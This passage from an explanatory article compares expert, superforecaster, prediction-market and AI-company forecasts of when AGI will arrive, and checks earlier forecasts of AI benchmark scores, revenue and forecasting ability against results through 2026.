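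Preparation probably mattered too. The members discussed this one subject for weeks, and about five had some expertise in it, while XPT participants had 59 questions to get through.

The less flattering explanation is selection, since Samotsvety recruited some members through social connections in effective altruism, where belief in early AGI is common. But the five members who had not been highly engaged in that movement before joining still gave a 26% chance of AGI within 20 years, so selection for involvement in the movement explains only a small part of the gap. Epoch AI, which had asked for Samotsvety's 2023 update, rated it the best of the judgment-based forecasts it reviewed. Samotsvety's record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year, so this rating is an opinion about the reasoning.

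### The expert panel's dates

LEAP surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system is compared with human performance in 2025, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the human labour.

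A footnote to the same post defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition raises the performance standard but drops the cost limit and the requirement that AI succeed in every occupation. The main-text definition is more precise and appears beside the results, so panelists probably used that one.

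LEAP panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it does. The median was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The chance of AGI by those years is below 50%, although the years sound like even odds when quoted alone. For experts, the chance by 2050 is 80% × 50% = 40%. The same multiplication gives a 20% chance by 2039, their 25% year, and a 60% chance by 2065, their 75% year. A straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts the overall chance at 50% in around 2057. This is rough, since multiplying the medians of two separate answers need not give any typical panelist's view. If the superforecasters' probabilities have a similar shape, their even-odds year is around 2054.

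The superforecasters' date was 14 years later than the experts' in the XPT but is three years earlier in LEAP. The superforecasters' dates have moved earlier even though LEAP's definition is in most respects harder to meet than the XPT's. One exception is that it requires nothing like the XPT's Atari game. The change in the experts' dates is less informative, because LEAP's experts are mostly different people and include economists and policy researchers.

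FRI's question about AI's impact is better evidence that the two groups have converged, because it follows the same people. Panelists assign probabilities to the levels AI might reach by 2040 on a ten-level scale by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards rank at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.17. The public's average moved only from 7.18 to 7.25.

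Participants disagreed a good deal, which these averages don't show. About 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, while 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. In the new wave, experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, while superforecasters gave them 23% and 8.5%.

### The three-scenario question

LEAP's first wave also described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and develops cures for cancer by itself. FRI first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

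FRI had asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, but so might someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Only the second person's answer is a probability. After critics pointed this out, FRI rewrote the result in late 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question avoids this problem because respondents give the probability that a majority will agree.

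Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot, including AI that handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. They argued that the lack of a slower option nudged respondents towards expecting fast progress. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers outcomes below the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. But this means that panelists who chose the same scenario may have held very different expectations.

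### AI researchers and company heads

Wording has an even larger effect in surveys by the research project AI Impacts. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. It also asked when machines could do the same for every occupation. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, assuming science continues without disruption. The two dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close together because occupations consist of tasks.

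The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the date from the 2022 survey. AI Impacts has since published results from December 2024 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI. That could make the dates too early, but it cannot explain why two dates from the same sample are so far apart.

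Company heads expect AGI much sooner. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark still held roughly this view in September 2025, and explains why its author was sceptical.

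Todd compared recent forecasts with events and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months took six to 18 months. If the same factor applied to Anthropic's forecast of about two years, powerful AI would arrive between early 2027 and early 2031. But Todd compared only short-range predictions, and small errors in those may grow over longer periods.

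### The latest dates together

| Source | What has to happen | Latest forecast | Date of forecast or reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four tests, including an Atari game | Median September 2027 | July–October 2026 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes four harder tests, including robotic assembly | Median November 2030 | July–October 2026 |
| Manifold, main market | AI could pass a high-quality Turing test | Mean 2046 | 9 May 2026 |
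| Manifold, copy of Metaculus | Same as Metaculus's general AI | Mean 2036 | April 2026 |
| Samotsvety | AI could pass a Turing test against a well-informed human with expert help | Average median 2041 | 21 January 2023 |
| LEAP experts | Most panelists agree that AI beats strong professionals in all non-physical occupations | 2050 if before 2100; even odds around 2057 | April–May 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Same as LEAP experts | 2047 if before 2100; even odds perhaps around 2054 | April–May 2026 |
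| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | October 2023 |
| Anthropic | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | March 2025 |

Metaculus's users and LEAP's experts differ by about 27 years on when the chance of AGI reaches 50%, a much wider gap than the one between LEAP's experts and superforecasters. LEAP's definition does not require a robot, but it covers every non-physical occupation, and the AI Impacts results suggest that people give later dates when they think about whole occupations. An AI could pass all of Metaculus's tests and still be worse than a good lawyer at much of a lawyer's work. Metaculus's self-selected users may also be more likely to expect AGI soon. Both groups would need to answer both questions to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of who is answering.

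## How the forecasts on benchmarks fared

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be scored yet, but the deadlines for many forecasts of AI's benchmark results have passed. Most of those forecasts were too low. AI surpassed some of the LEAP panelists' forecasts for the end of 2026 within weeks of when they were made.

### The XPT's resolved questions

By September 2025 FRI knew the answers to 38 of the XPT's questions, out of 172 if each deadline counts separately. It published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the questions were about tests of AI's abilities:

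- MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. Google's Minerva model raised the record to about 50% in June 2022, as the tournament began. By the end of 2024 the record was 94.8%, the figure at which Metaculus settled a question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.
- MMLU is the exam benchmark in Metaculus's question on general AI. The best score rose from about 68% in spring 2022 to about 90% in 2024.
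- QuALITY asks multiple-choice questions about texts several thousand words long. When its creators introduced it, their best model answered 55% correctly and people answered 93.5%. AI scores then rose much further than the forecasters expected.
- The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school students. No AI system was near a medal in 2022, but AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

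Participants gave a median and other percentiles for the best score on a certain date, or for the year of the first gold medal, so the probability they assigned to each result has to be inferred from those percentiles. For example, a forecaster whose 90th percentile was a score of 80% gave a 10% chance to a score at least that high. If a result falls between two percentiles, the inference requires a curve through the points. For LEAP, FRI fits a standard distribution to each person's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, as LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) explains.

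These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each result between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, the product of these ratios. But improvements in language models contributed to all four, so together they are probably little stronger as evidence than one result alone. The results also surprised the experts, who had given each one a probability below 50%.

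*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which ran from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress then on benchmarks such as MATH, and the actual scores fell near the top of the ranges they had thought possible.

### Knowledge or optimism?

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

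The experts' advantage on AI disappeared when all topics were combined, partly because they did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

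Experts therefore expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, but were more accurate only in the field that moved fast. General optimism about technology would have produced the same pattern. It can't explain everything, because the AI specialists expected AI to reach certain benchmarks somewhat sooner than the other participants did, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, but optimism about one's own field still could. An AI question on which progress was disappointing would be a better test, but progress was fast on all four AI questions.

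Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, each did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would have failed badly on the MATH benchmark. The result supports extending trends as a starting point, but does not show that this works equally well for AI.

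FRI also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved short-run questions with their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so people who worried more about AI were about as accurate as those who worried less. The comparison could have missed a weak relationship, because 38 questions give a noisy measure of skill and participants' scores were close together. For now, though, neither camp can cite its short-run record as evidence that it is right about extinction.

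### LEAP's forecasts and what happened

LEAP's panelists made their forecasts after the XPT's errors on AI had become apparent, but still expected too little:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | – | – | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task at 80% success by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
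| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% | similar | similar | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI on difficult competitive programming problems. In a survey open from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than the median expert expected. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025.

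A reader who commented on FRI's article counted only 15 problems in the hard set. Both figures fit that count, since 33% would be five problems solved and 53% would be eight. The two figures may come from different models. FRI says the question will resolve at 33% or more, so 33% is the safer figure to use. According to the same reader, the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the number of problems solved by at least one model only from three to five. The experts' forecast was much too low, but the jump from one problem to five exaggerates how far AI in general had advanced.

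The error on FrontierMath is harder to attribute to a small test, because the benchmark has several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In LEAP's early waves, 23% of the experts expected AI to saturate it by the end of 2030. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI than most panelists, forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

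The software-task question uses the time horizon measure from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026. It doubled before the wave closed, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts and superforecasters had expected nearly all of that progress to take until December. Todd had forecast six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and in October he thought this was on track.

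An increase from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months. That is close to the long-run trend METR published in 2025, but slower than the growth since 2024. Todd says he made early mistakes for the same reason, because it was unclear in 2025 whether the faster trend would last and he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly scores rise once they leave the bottom of the scale, where going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

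On longer tasks, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts. FRI asked when AI would complete tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts on every AI benchmark. Todd's summary that superforecasters underestimated AI more than experts did fits the earlier forecasts better than those of spring 2026.

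### The Millennium Prize forecast

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of seven famous math problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In August and September of that year, LEAP asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of them. The median expert forecast was a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

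Sceptics pointed to the base rate of one Millennium problem solved in 25 years. They argued that these problems may need new concepts, unlike Olympiad problems, which can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques. Some thought language models could not produce such concepts. More optimistic panelists replied that AI gets clear feedback in mathematics because proofs can be checked. They also cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving a problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Many sceptics ignored this or discounted it as publicity.

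In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. DeepMind's head had predicted the date to within a couple of months but named the wrong company. The base rate was a poor guide. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new insight. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was much further off, expecting AI to solve an open problem of this kind in about 2054.

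The forecast may still be scored as correct. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which several panelists gave as a reason for low forecasts. Todd notes that formal validation of OpenAI's solution could take several years, so if FRI waits for it, the 2027 question could resolve "no" even if the solution is correct.

### AI's own forecasting

FRI also runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the forecasts of AI systems with those of superforecasters. About half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold. In LEAP's fifth wave, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

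Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes explanations from superforecasters, several of whom expected AI to win early because of the benchmark's design. Looking up data helps on many questions, and with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one might eventually pass the mark by luck. The superforecasters were therefore not necessarily more impressed by AI, and a forecast of 2028 on those grounds is weak evidence of when AI will have better judgement than people.

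In October 2025, the best language model in FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, closing the gap of 0.020 would take about one and a quarter years, so FRI projected parity in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

Parity came slightly earlier than that projection. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from forecasting platforms. A test comparing the accuracy of Cassi's system with that of the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a difference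 this large would often arise by chance if the two were equally accurate. FRI therefore described the result as parity rather than a victory for AI.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had last taken part in July 2024. They had mostly worked alone and updated little, although teamwork had been one source of their advantage in the original tournaments. AI systems now answer different questions, so FRI has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it concedes that this comparison grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, since an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The company has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its complaint about the old baseline is sound, and FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for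 autumn 2026.

Metaculus has a more recent human baseline. Each season it pits a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the best AI bots on questions that are still open. A negative score means that the humans did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these scores for the bots:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
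| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead in these contests as evidence against parity, but by 2026 that lead had almost disappeared. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The Metaculus results make it unlikely that FRI's old baseline alone produced parity, although the professionals are not the same people as Good Judgment's superforecasters. The results also cover only short-term questions, so they don't show how well AI would forecast events decades away.

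### People who expected fast progress

The AI Digest, a website about AI's capabilities, ran a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. Its 421 respondents came mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

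| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

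The respondents came very close on two benchmarks but were too optimistic on SWE-bench Verified. Their accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the reported record jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% too low and the median made after it was about 10% too high, so the combined forecast was almost exactly right.

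Even so, the AI Digest's respondents did better on FrontierMath than LEAP's panelists, who forecast later and with more information. Todd's 32% for the end of 2026 was high for LEAP's panel, but the AI Digest's respondents had expected 40% a year earlier. Belief in early AGI does not seem to be the reason, because survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected them later.

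Revenue growth surprised even this group. The survey's starting figure was out of date; the three companies' combined revenue was nearer $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point, but it grew almost fivefold. Among respondents who gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, only 58% gave one that contained the true revenue, compared with 70% to 87% on the benchmarks.

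Metaculus users also came close on FrontierMath. The last estimate shown for *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* was 42.4%, slightly above the result, although only 22 people took part. Late estimates need careful interpretation, however. The community's final forecast on Barnett's MATH question was 95%, almost exactly right, but the question had been open for three years and the answer was nearly known by the end. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved "no", but AI passed 85% within the following nine months.

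Some forecasts did predict faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion.

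Todd found the same error among LEAP's superforecasters, who expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July. His comparison covers only some of LEAP's questions, and he had argued publicly in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he had a stake in the result. He does include his own misses, and both of his formal forecasts that fell outside his stated ranges predicted slower progress than occurred.

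The cautious forecasters were right about the wider economy. Most of those Todd examined expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and none has appeared. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, only slightly below the actual figure of 5.7%. The XPT superforecasters argued that firms adopt new technology slowly, and this has so far held up much better than their benchmark forecasts, even though AI companies' sales have grown faster than almost anyone predicted.
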